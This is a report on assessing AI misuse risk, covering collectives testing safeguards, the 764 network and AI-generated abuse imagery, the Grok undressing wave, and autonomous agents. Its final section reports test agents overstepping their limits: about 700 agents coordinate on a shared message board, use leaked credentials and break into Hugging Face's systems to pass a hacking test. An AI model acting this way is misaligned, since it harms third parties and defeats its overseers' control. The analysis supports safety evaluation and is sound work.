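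These cases are unusual because researchers study the groups that cause enough trouble to attract attention. Nobody knows how many channels fall apart before they achieve anything, so the famous cases don't establish how long a typical collective lasts. Doubt that a collective will last long enough is most convincing for projects that need months of secret, patient work, such as developing a biological weapon. It is much less convincing for stealing data or abusing a model, which may take only a few days. The Discord group had reportedly used Mythos for two weeks before the public found out. Some violent networks, such as 764, also survive the arrest of individual members.

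### Testing a group instead of a person

Evaluators could give 200 volunteers the same task, such as bypassing one of a model's safeguards. Half would work alone, and half would share a channel where they could post prompts, scripts and failures. Both groups should have the same total working time and budget. The evaluators would record when each group first succeeds, how many different approaches it tries and how many of its members can do the task by the end. If both groups take equally long to reach a first success, but 90 people in the channel end up with a working method and only two of those working alone do, most of the added danger comes from people copying methods that work.

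Some trials should divide access as well as knowledge among volunteers. Evaluators could give one volunteer a contractor's login to a practice system and another a leaked list of addresses, without telling either that the two can be used together. This would test whether a group can assemble the pieces without a leader, and whether an AI system that reads the group's channel helps.

Small trials can't rule out rare successes. If 50 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a group that made 200 independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. To rule out a rate of 1%, evaluators would need about 300 independent failures. Automation could make this practical, but 300 runs of nearly the same prompt would provide much less evidence than trying 300 different ideas.

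A second measurement should track how quickly a jailbreak spreads after one person finds it. The evaluators could give one volunteer a working jailbreak and time how long half the channel takes to reproduce it. They should compare this with the time the developer's staff need to notice and block it. If half the channel can reproduce the jailbreak within two hours and a fix takes two days, an assessment that assumes one user will greatly underestimate the misuse.

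Developers also need to test whether they can recognise a group spread across many accounts. Members of a collective are real people with their own bank cards, homes and habits, so the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that exposed the distillation campaigns may be missing. Developers might still link the accounts through similar prompts, but thousands of innocent people also copy prompts from popular posts. The test should include harmless viral prompts and count how often the developer wrongly flags people who copied them.

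For restricted models, the testers should also behave as the Discord group reportedly did and ask the model only to build simple websites. A classifier for dangerous requests would have nothing to detect, so the developer would have to notice that the wrong people were using the model, perhaps because a login intended for one contractor was active in several places at once.

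## Violent online networks without a fixed ideology, and minors

The Com, short for "the Community", is a loose network of online groups whose members hack companies, blackmail children into harming themselves and carry out violent attacks. Its members share methods as other loose collectives do, but many mainly want a reputation within the network, and many are children. Some members of the hacking groups Scattered Spider, LAPSUS$ and ShinyHunters appear to have ties to encrypted channels that The Com uses, according to *IOCTA 2026* (2026), a cybercrime report by the EU police agency Europol.

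### How these networks differ from terrorist groups

According to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), EU law defines terrorist offences as crimes that could seriously damage a country or an international organisation and that aim to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise basic institutions. An attacker can meet this definition without belonging to an organisation or killing anyone. The 22 terrorist attacks completed in the EU in 2025 killed six people, and lone attackers carried out 12 of the attacks. A policy that lists "terrorists" among its attackers, as OpenAI's does, suggests a narrower category of organisations that have a cause, choose targets to advance it and want to kill many people.

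The table compares the usual profile with 764, a network within The Com, and with the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025.

| Element | Usual terrorism profile | 764 and similar groups | Palm Springs bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Political or religious | Often none, or a mixture | Opposition to human procreation |
| Organisation | Leaders and members | Small groups that split and re-form | One alleged helper |
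| Targets | Chosen to advance the cause | Vulnerable people, mostly girls | A fertility clinic |
| Harm | Many deaths at once | Repeated abuse of separate victims | One large explosion |

Testers who assume the usual type of attacker would check whether a model helps with weapons. That check might cover a bomber, but it would miss most of what the online network 764 does.

### The FBI's category and its critics

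The FBI classifies 764 as "nihilistic violent extremism". According to Klippenstein's *Pre-Teen Terrorists*, it defines people in this category as driven by "a hatred of society at large and a desire to bring about its collapse" through indiscriminate chaos. The researcher Jacob Ware told Lawfare that the term first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of someone who had murdered his parents and planned to kill President Trump.

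The definition also requires the crimes to further political, social or religious goals. Parents for Peace, an organisation that helps people leave extremist movements, points out that this is hard to reconcile with nihilism, the view that no goal has meaning. The category is also very wide. It covers 764, No Lives Matter, Maniacs Murder Cult and the True Crime Community, whose methods differ but whose members often meet in the same online spaces, as Lawfare explains. Just Security objects that some attackers dismissed as nihilistic had a clear moral and political logic. Argentino adds in *Beyond the Headlines* that using the term as another name for 764 or The Com is a mistake. The EU has no agreed definition.

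The category may be useful to police, because an arrest in one group can give them leads on another that uses the same channels. It is much less useful for assessing AI misuse, because it doesn't indicate what an offender would ask a model to do. Someone who blackmails children might want fake images, while someone planning a bombing might want technical advice.

### How 764 operates

A 15-year-old founded the online network 764 in 2021, according to Klippenstein. Members befriend vulnerable children on gaming platforms, social media and sometimes channels where young people discuss their mental health. Once a child shares an intimate image or a secret, members threaten to expose it unless the child obeys. The demands can escalate to self-harm, cruelty to animals or violence against other people.

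Members record what they force victims to do and show it to one another. Europol (2026) reports that members gain status by producing or extorting more extreme content. A victim who obeys may face worse demands, because the offender needs something new to impress the others. Some members also want sexual gratification or a sense of belonging, and some subgroups hope to bring down society.

Victims are typically aged 10 to 17, though some are as young as nine, according to CBS News' *FBI warns of rise in "764" online extremist network targeting children nationwide*. Europol says the extortion groups mostly target underage girls. In the UK, by contrast, boys aged 14 to 17 made 98% of the 394 sexual blackmail reports that children sent to the Report Remove helpline in 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026).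 An assessor who relied on such general statistics would probably overlook most of 764's victims.

Europol describes The Com's networks as "largely composed of children", aged 8 to 17, while Klippenstein reports that the FBI puts members' ages at 11 to 25. Neither range shows what share of the offenders are minors. The distinction between offenders and victims is also unclear, because members coerce some children into hurting others. Mick Moran, who runs the Irish Internet Hotline, calls the abuse "kid-on-kid" in the Irish Examiner's *'The Com'*.

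Young suspects are common in terrorism cases too. Of the 463 people arrested for terrorist offences in the EU in 2025 whose age Europol knows, 130 (28%) were 18 or younger. But 108 of those 130 were suspects in jihadist cases, so the figure is weak evidence about The Com.

The FBI had more than 250 investigations into 764 in May 2025, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). The Washington Times (2026) reported that it was investigating more than 350 people by February 2026, and CBS News later reported more than 450 cases. In November, the FBI's deputy director told Congress that the bureau had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, and reported an increase of about 85% this year, according to IANS's *US* (2026). That total covers the whole category, so it isn't comparable with the earlier counts. Some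 of the growth may come from closer attention, since the label is new and the FBI has set up a dedicated unit.

Police had made arrests in at least 33 countries by May 2026, in cases involving almost 5,400 victims, according to figures cited by Malkki, a researcher at the University of Helsinki. The victims include organisations as well as people.

### Evidence and warnings about AI

There is little public evidence that 764 uses AI. Europol's cybercrime report doesn't mention AI in its account of The Com, although it describes a rise in AI-generated abuse images among other offenders.

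The evidence on images is stronger. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) reports that 3,443 of them were videos, up 26,385% in a year. That increase implies only about 13 videos in 2024, so it mainly reflects how recently the technology became usable.

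Children are also reporting more images of themselves that they believe are fake. Report Remove received 420 reports that included such images in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal material, but the children themselves judged whether images were fake, and the category includes ordinary photo editing. The foundation warns that such images leave children vulnerable to blackmail, but doesn't report how many of these children had been blackmailed.

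An offender usually has to win a child's trust to obtain an intimate image. Fake images might remove that obstacle for networks like 764, because an offender could use a convincing fake to threaten a child who had never sent an image. Those responsible need not belong to a violent network, and some are pupils at the victim's own school.

Claims about impersonation have less support. Europol says that AI tools have improved offenders' grooming techniques, but it cites no case of a member of The Com using AI to pose as another child. An Irish children's charity warns that abusers reuse images of victims to generate more. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown*, a dark-web forum user predicts that making whole abuse films will soon require no technical skill, which is evidence of what some offenders hope for rather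 than what they can do.

Europol reports that extremists have used AI applications for preliminary research in planning attacks. The finding covers extremists in general, and Europol doesn't say how much the research helped them.

### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man drove a car bomb to the Palm Springs clinic. The explosion killed him, injured others and destroyed the building, but damaged no embryos. Officials called it possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*).

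Prosecutors charged a 32-year-old man from Washington state with supplying chemicals to the bomber. Their affidavit cites records from an AI chat application, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The records allegedly show that in January the bomber researched how to make powerful explosions, three days before the Washington man came to stay with him for two weeks and nearly four months before the attack.

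The department's announcement doesn't name the application or describe its answers, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot provided any uplift. The bomber might have found the same information elsewhere. He also allegedly had a partner who sent him materials and ran experiments with him, which may have helped much more than the chatbot. These are allegations in a criminal complaint, not findings by a court.

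The bomber was an adult who said he believed that people should not be born without their consent. He had met the other man through fringe online forums, but chose a target that matched his beliefs. His case is therefore evidence that a violent extremist consulted a chatbot, but not that networks like 764 do.

Such records could also help prevent attacks. Europol reports that in a Belgian case from September 2025, two young men's internet searches about making explosives led to their detection.

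### Japanese teenagers and AI-assisted intrusions

Japanese police have described several cases in which minors allegedly used ChatGPT to attack companies. None of the suspects has a reported link to 764.

In early 2025, police arrested boys aged 14, 15 and 16 over intrusions into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the boys used ChatGPT to develop a program that logged in to customers' accounts and signed up for phone lines, and that the 16-year-old led the development. According to The Star's *Online clandestine crimes spreading among Japanese children* (2025), they allegedly bought more than 3 billion IDs and passwords from someone on Telegram, then resold the lines for cryptocurrency worth ¥7.5 million. One of them said he wanted attention on social media.

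In December 2025, police arrested a 17-year-old over a cyberattack on the operator of Kaikatsu Club, a chain of internet cafes. He allegedly obtained about 7.25 million membership records with a program he made using ChatGPT. Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025) reports that he admitted the charges and told investigators that finding vulnerabilities was fun.

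Another boy allegedly cancelled 46,812 accounts on the anime streaming service Bandai Channel in November 2025, when he was in his last year of junior high school. He was 15, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026). The company had to briefly suspend the service. Jiji Press' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* reports that he found the vulnerability himself by analysing the company's data traffic, then used ChatGPT to write the program that exploited it.

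These cases show that teenagers with AI tools can cause large disruptions, but not how much the tools helped. The Bandai suspect began learning to program in about the fourth grade and might have written the program without help. The cases also include only suspects whom police found and whose use of ChatGPT police chose to mention, so they may not be representative.

### Education levels, deterrence and age limits

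Someone who started programming in the fourth grade could have about five years' experience by the end of junior high school. An assessor who estimated skill from formal education would still rank him below Anthropic's example of a novice, who has an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The assessor would therefore expect a biology graduate with no programming experience to be a more dangerous hacker than him.

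An assessment could also overrate the teenager. He may know a great deal about websites and nothing about laboratories, so a high score in programming shouldn't move him up a general ranking. A 764 member may need little of either skill, and could find it more useful to know how other teenagers talk and what frightens them.

Deterrence depends on attackers weighing the likely punishment against what they hope to gain. A 15-year-old may not know the penalty, or may expect a light one because of his age. If he wants notoriety, a public arrest might seem like a reward. Blocking him may only give him another challenge. When Bandai Namco Filmworks, which runs the streaming service, cut off the suspect's access, he changed his network address about 30 times and continued.

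An arrest can stop an individual even if the threat of arrest doesn't deter him. Police identified the Bandai suspect from communication records, according to Adnkronos' *Japanese Boy Arrested for Booting Users off Streaming Service* (2026). But a developer that relies on the threat of prosecution shouldn't assume that it deters teenagers as well as it deters employees with careers to lose.

A strict age limit might have kept the Japanese suspects from using ChatGPT, if they didn't lie about their ages or borrow a parent's account. It would also exclude many harmless users. OpenAI's *Protecting Teen ChatGPT Users* (2026), a plan for Japan, notes that many young people there already use AI to write reports, study languages and develop ideas. A restricted version for teenagers could block sexual and violent content, but it would probably still help with programming, and a request for a program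 that logs in to a website can look like homework.

Age checks have a further weakness when children abuse other children. They might keep adults out of a chat service for under-18s, but a 16-year-old offender would pass the same check as his victims.

### Manipulation and harm to separate victims

A would-be bioterrorist needs help with rare technical knowledge, but a 764 member is more likely to benefit from a model that can keep up a friendship for weeks, imitate a teenager's writing or voice, and produce convincing images. A model might be very good at all of these even if it counts as harmless on a virology test.

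Research on persuasion covers only part of how these offenders manipulate children. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, adults typically chatted for 14 minutes about public policy. An offender in 764 may spend weeks grooming a lonely child, and eventually relies on threats rather than arguments. The experiments can't show whether a model would be good at grooming and coercing a child, or whether it would detect the abuse and refuse to continue.

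AI's largest effect might be to increase the number of victims. In an invented example, an offender who spends 20 hours a week on messages, at five hours per victim, can control four people at a time. If a model wrote most of the messages and cut his work to one hour per victim, he could control 20. Across 200 such offenders, the number of victims at any time would rise from 800 to 4,000.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework might not capture this increase at all, because it measures severe harm by the deaths or losses from a single incident. Each victim would count as a separate incident, and most victims would survive. The company's Preparedness Framework also counts grave injuries, but an evaluator would have to decide whether to add up injuries caused by many unconnected offenders over several years.

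A developer could reasonably keep these harms out of its catastrophic-risk framework. Halting development or guarding model weights against spies would do little for a child facing blackmail today, while content filters, reports to the police and cooperation with helplines might do a lot. Adding every serious crime to the framework could also distract from the dangers it exists to prevent. But the developer may then have no threshold that requires it to test whether a model could contribute to these harms before releasing it. The Internet Watch Foundation wants companies to evaluate and safeguard their models before release, which they could do under a separate policy with its own thresholds.

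### Testing without harming children

An assessment of these networks should estimate how many people one offender could harm in a year, how long the abuse would last and how many victims would be seriously injured. It should record offenders' ages and experience separately from their education, and consider status and excitement as motives alongside money and ideology.

Some obvious experiments would be unethical or illegal. Researchers can't expose children to realistic blackmail to see whether a model makes it more effective. In many countries, making or possessing a sexual image of a child is a crime, and a tester's good intentions may not be a defence. A developer therefore can't check an image model by requesting such images and counting how many it produces.

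Testers could instead examine the filter and the image generator separately. They could send prohibited requests to the filter with the generator disconnected, and record only whether the filter blocks them. They could measure how well the model preserves a person's likeness using ordinary, fully clothed photographs of consenting adults. These tests would estimate the danger only indirectly, and a filter's score would mean little for a downloadable model whose users can remove the filter. Europol reports that offenders often use offline models to avoid moderation. For those models, developers would need to work with organisations that can lawfully handle abuse material, and look for ways to keep the models from being able to produce it.

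Manipulation tests could also use adult volunteers. Over several weeks, a model could try to persuade them to reveal a made-up secret or break a harmless rule of the experiment. The volunteers would know they might be manipulated, and they could leave at any time. These safeguards would make the test safer but less realistic, since 764's victims often feel they can't leave. Child-protection specialists could help judge which findings might apply to children.

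Teenagers could safely take part in some cybersecurity tests. Members of a school programming club could try to break into a practice network, some with an AI agent and some without, with their parents' consent and an ethics committee's approval. Evaluators could give adult graduates the same task. If the teenagers did better, level of education would be a poor way to rank attackers for that task.

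Developers should also test how their staff respond when someone blackmails a child into misusing a model. The child's account might contain the same prohibited requests as an offender's. Banning the account could stop those requests, but it could also provoke the blackmailer or cut the child off from a source of help. Evaluators could give staff fictional case files and measure how often they recognise coercion and how quickly they refer the child to a helpline or the police.

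## People whose intent forms after they gain access

Assessments built on uplift trials usually treat the number of people who want to cause harm as fixed, so a model can add to the danger only by making those people more capable. But a tool that is easy to use may lead some people to cause harm they would not otherwise have caused. The number of attackers would then depend partly on the tool, and a trial that measures volunteers' skill would not detect this.

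Some people who misuse AI have no intent to cause harm when they open an account. They might try something out of curiosity and later use it to hurt someone, find a harmful act so easy that it becomes tempting, or develop a grievance over weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

### Opportunity as a cause of crime

Criminologists have argued about a similar question since the 1970s. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979, holds that a predatory crime requires a likely offender to meet a suitable target when no capable guardian is present. The guardian can be a neighbour or co-worker whose presence deters the offender. The theory assumes that likely offenders exist, and it explains how crime can rise even if nobody becomes more inclined to commit it. For example, burglary increased in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, when more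 homes stood empty during the day and electronic goods became light enough to carry off.

Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, argued that tempting opportunities draw people into crime. A shop that makes stealing easy leads more people to steal and lets each thief steal more efficiently. Uplift trials measure something like the gain in efficiency, but not how many more people are drawn in.

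Felson and Clarke call opportunity a "root cause" of crime because no crime can happen without it, but that doesn't show that more opportunities produce more offenders. Their better evidence comes from cases in which an opportunity disappeared. In 1980, Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 that year to 54,208 in 1986, apparently because impulsive thieves had no helmet and stood out. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000 over the same period and bicycle thefts fell, so many of the thieves evidently hadn't been determined to steal a vehicle.

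### Curiosity and fake nude images

People may cause harm out of curiosity alone when they use programs that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. A pupil who tries one on a classmate's picture to see whether it works has already made an abusive image, and may then show it to friends. Unlike the members of 764, he may not have planned to coerce anyone.

The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Among the teenagers, 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them, and 10% personally knew a victim. The few respondents who admitted making images said the tools were easy to find through app stores, search engines and social media. Common Sense Media (2026) cites an earlier Thorn study in which about one in ten children aged 9 to 17 knew someone who had used AI to make nude images of other children.

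These figures don't show what share of pupils make the images. If one boy in a school of 1,000 makes them and 100 pupils know him, 10% of the school will report knowing an offender, although only 0.1% are offenders. The survey also gives little evidence about motives. A pupil who found the tool in an app store may have been curious, or may have been looking for a way to humiliate someone.

### The wave of Grok images

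In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a stranger's post with the request, and Grok would publish the altered picture. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared an image Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

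The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated about three million sexualised images over a slightly longer period. It classified 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Its total is higher partly because it included men and children as well as women. It also counted people in swimwear, and it couldn't tell from the images alone whether the people shown had consented.

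In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year and found that 8,500 users had requested them, an average of about 2.4 each. This suggests many occasional users, but the sample was incomplete, so someone who made a hundred images might appear in it only twice. Just over half of the images showed people in minimal attire. In some cases, teenage girls had posted photos of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and men replied with sexual requests. According to AI Forensics (2026), which published Bouchaud's report, users did not have to get around any safeguards because simple requests worked.

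*Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, examined 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January and found that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial share of the abuse. More than half of the requests contained similar or repeated wording, so many users may have copied what they saw others type.

Most of these people may have already made such images elsewhere before moving to Grok. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported one researcher's count of about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on Grok over a single day. The other leading websites averaged 79 an hour, according to TechSpot, so at that rate their entire output would equal about 1% of Grok's. However, people can also make such images privately with apps, and nobody knows how many of Grok's users had done so.

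The wave is good evidence that the number of people who do something harmful can grow very quickly, but it doesn't show how much of the growth came from the tool being easy to use. Grok could already make these images before 31 December. The changes that day were the publicity and the example set by the platform's owner, who treated the feature as a joke. The counts also don't distinguish people who had never wanted such an image from those who had wanted one but lacked a convenient tool. This distinction matters for judging blame, but less for predicting how many people will misuse the next tool.

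### Violence after conversations with a chatbot

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. She later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police named her.

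Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April. One complaint alleges that the model GPT-4o played a crucial role in the shooting and that OpenAI's safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Thirty people present at the shooting filed further complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). These claims are allegations, and Altman's apology for not alerting the police, reported by Newsday, is not an admission that the chatbot contributed to the attack. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) describes the April complaints as part of a wave of lawsuits claiming that ChatGPT helped people commit lethal violence.

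A record of violent conversations before an attack fits at least three explanations. The chatbot may have strengthened a grievance, the person may have already decided to attack and used the chatbot like a diary, or the chatbot may have discouraged the attack without preventing it. The published details of the Tumbler Ridge case begin when the attacker's chatbot account was already alarming enough to flag, so they don't show when her intent formed.

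More such cases wouldn't be enough to show whether chatbots contribute to violence. If 40% of young adults regularly use a chatbot, about 40% of young attackers will have chatbot records even if chatbots have no effect. Lawsuits also come only from cases that ended badly, so they leave out any conversations in which a chatbot dissuaded someone from an attack. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare violence among users and similar non-users. Even then, the comparison could be skewed because angry and isolated people may be more likely to seek out long conversations.

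### How a rare change of mind adds up

A tool with many users can create many new offenders even if it changes only a tiny fraction of its users. If a model has ten million users and one in 100,000 turns to serious harm because of it, there will be 100 new offenders, five times as many as in a committed group of 20 people.

The newcomers may be less dangerous individually, because they have less patience and preparation. All the figures in this example are invented. Half of the committed group succeed, which gives 10 successful attacks, and the table shows how many the newcomers would add.

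| Share of users who turn to harm | New offenders | Successes if 2% succeed | Successes if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |

If one in 100,000 users turns to harm, more than 10% of these newcomers must succeed for them to cause more successful attacks than the committed group. Their success rate might be well below 10% with a model that gives advice, but a capable agent could raise it above that. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both the share of users who turn to harm and their chance of success.

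The share will differ widely between harms. Felson and Clarke argue that opportunities are specific to each offence, and the Grok figures can't be applied to weapons. Making a sexual image took one sentence, and the user saw the result immediately. A biological weapon would take months of work, giving someone who had come to the idea casually many chances to lose interest or reconsider. Clarke believes that opportunity matters for every kind of crime, but the few committed attackers probably still account for most of the risk from mass-casualty weapons.

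### Whether people just go elsewhere

A developer might object that refusing these people achieves nothing, because they will use another tool. Criminologists call this displacement, and Clarke treats it as the test of whether opportunity causes crime. If opportunity only determines when and where people offend, removing it will move the crime, but if opportunity is a cause, removing it will prevent some of the crime.

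Most of the evidence supports Clarke. Felson and Clarke cite a Dutch review of 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and 33 found some. No study found that as much crime moved as the measures had prevented. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of prevention projects. According to Clarke's summary, 68 of the 102 studies found no displacement, and 39 found that crime also fell beyond the measures' intended reach.

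Displacement may still be larger than its critics think. One of Clarke's main examples is the removal of poisonous carbon monoxide from household gas in England and Wales. Between 1958 and 1977, annual suicides by gas fell by about 2,600, while total suicides fell by about 1,350, or a quarter. Suicides by other methods rose by nearly 1,300, which could mean that switching to other methods offset up to half of the reduction in gas suicides. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since suicide was increasing in other European countries.

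These reviews also mostly concern physical places, and switching between online services takes much less effort than moving between places. A drug dealer who loses a good corner may find no other with the same parking, bus stop and customers, whereas someone whose request Grok refuses can open another website in seconds. Clarke's study of steering locks is a closer parallel. When England required the locks only on new cars, thieves turned to older ones, but when Germany required them on all cars, thefts fell and stayed down. A safeguard that only one AI developer adopts is like the English rule if people can switch to an equally easy tool elsewhere.

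There is some direct evidence of resilience online. Members of 4chan's Adult Requests board ask one another to make sexual images of real people, a practice *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) also documents. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts on the board rose relative to a statistical comparison after the US House passed a law against such images in April 2025. The evidence is weak (p = 0.10), and 4chan had just been offline for 11 days. People who seek out a dedicated board are also probably more committed than someone who copies a joke on X.

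The Grok case doesn't show whether restrictions made users stop or only move elsewhere. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. According to AI Forensics, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But users could still make sexual images in private on Grok's own app and website, and researchers couldn't count how many had moved there.

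### Why friction may stop casual users

A committed attacker who meets a refusal will rephrase the request, open another account or switch models, as the attacker in the OALABS logs did. Someone who had the idea a minute ago may stop. If a barrier turns away 80% of the 100 newcomers in the earlier example but 5% of the 20 committed attackers, it leaves 20 newcomers and 19 committed attackers. That barrier would look nearly useless in a test with committed attackers, although it reduced the total from 120 people to 39.

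Felson and Clarke group preventive measures by whether they increase effort or risk, reduce rewards, or remove excuses. A refusal can do several of these, because it makes the user work harder and, by telling him that the request is unacceptable, removes the excuse that the company didn't mind. Requiring payment increases the perceived risk because the company then has the user's billing details, but it also lets the company profit from misuse.

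CIR's analysts took 15 minutes on 9 January to find two workarounds for making child abuse material with Grok. A committed offender could have found them too. But a filter for the most common phrases might still have stopped much of the copying, because many requests used nearly the same words.

Friction is less effective once a grievance has grown for months, because by then the user may be as persistent as any other determined attacker. A ban can also achieve little, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account shows. Age limits are weak barriers too. In a Thorn (2026) survey, nearly half of the minors said they had used a platform, website or app before reaching its minimum age.

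### Testing default behaviour and measuring drift

OpenAI tests a model variant that rarely refuses, which makes sense for determined attackers, but refusals are a large part of what needs testing for casual users. Evaluators should therefore also send plain requests from a new account, without special prompts or second attempts, and record how often the model complies. A model that experts can jailbreak in an hour but refuses 99% of plain requests is much safer against casual misuse than one that complies immediately.

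Evaluators should also measure how easy the first harmful use is. This includes how many minutes and steps it takes, whether the user has to pay or prove his identity, and whether the tool is part of an app he already has open. For tools built into social networks, evaluators should check whether users can see other people's harmful requests, since they may copy them.

Measuring how many ordinary users drift into harm requires very large samples. If one in 100,000 did so, a survey of 1,200 people would include an average of 0.012 offenders. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, a developer would have to follow about 300,000 randomly chosen new accounts and find no offender among them. It could use automated classifiers so that staff read only flagged conversations, but would still miss anyone who moved to another service before acting.

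Such a count would include people who would have offended anyway. To separate them from people whose intent formed after they gained access, a developer could give a new feature to a random half of its users first, then compare how many in each half try to harm someone by any means the developer can observe. If the feature is too risky for that, the developer could randomly vary how strongly it discourages misuse. For example, half of the users who ask for a sexual image of a real person could receive a plain refusal, and the other half a refusal that explains the harm to the person in the picture. The difference in how many try again would indicate how many had only a casual intent.

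Long conversations need their own test, because a model that discourages revenge in a new chat but endorses it after 300 messages would pass a test made up of single questions. Evaluators could work with psychologists to design simulated users who begin with a mild grievance, such as resentment of a former employer, and return to it over hundreds of messages. The evaluators would check whether the model becomes more willing to endorse revenge and whether it suggests talking to someone else.

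## AI agents that act with little human direction

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on practice targets, and they attacked Hugging Face to try to improve their chances of passing. The agents in earlier sections also chose many of their own methods, but they were working for someone who wanted to break in.

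### Four levels of human direction

People direct agents to different degrees, and four levels cover most cases:

| Level | What the person decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered steps | Each action | A hacker dictates every command to the agent |
| Set goal | The aim, but not the method | The Cairn operator tells agents to break into an online shop |
| Exceeded goal | The aim, which the agent pursues beyond the limits of its task | An agent that has to repair a program breaks into a supplier's server to get a missing file |
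| No relevant instruction | Nothing connected to the harm | An agent that has to sort emails copies itself to another company's computers |

All the examples except the Cairn one are invented. GTG-1002's campaign falls between attacks where people order the steps and attacks where they set only a goal, because the operators let Claude choose what to probe but approved the main stages of each attack.

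An agent can improvise a great deal without exceeding its goal. The Cairn agents worked for hours without help, but they attacked the shops their operator had picked. The same act can also belong at different levels. One agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. It exceeded its goal if its operator wanted only published information, but not if he had told it to collect whatever it could reach. An assessor therefore needs the agent's instructions as well as a record of its actions.

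### Why misuse and autonomy assessments can miss exceeded goals

A misuse assessment starts with a person who wants to cause harm, but the customer only wants his program repaired. He would pass an identity check, and a filter would not flag his request.

In an autonomy assessment, evaluators look for signs that a model might escape human control, for example by copying itself or sabotaging its developer's work. Irregular's two entries for the AI model, self-improvement and autonomous replication, are of this kind. The repair agent might show no such signs, because it is still pursuing the goal its operator gave it. The misuse and autonomy evaluators could therefore both miss the break-in, even if they did their work properly.

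OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks comes closer to covering these agents, since it covers what a model can do without human intervention. But it concerns only whether a model can break into a server, not how often it would do so unasked. The threshold may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting its framework.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off safeguards it applies to its public products. It intended the agents to work alone and without internet access.

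Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

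On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. This grew into a message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems the next day, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on dozens of servers and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

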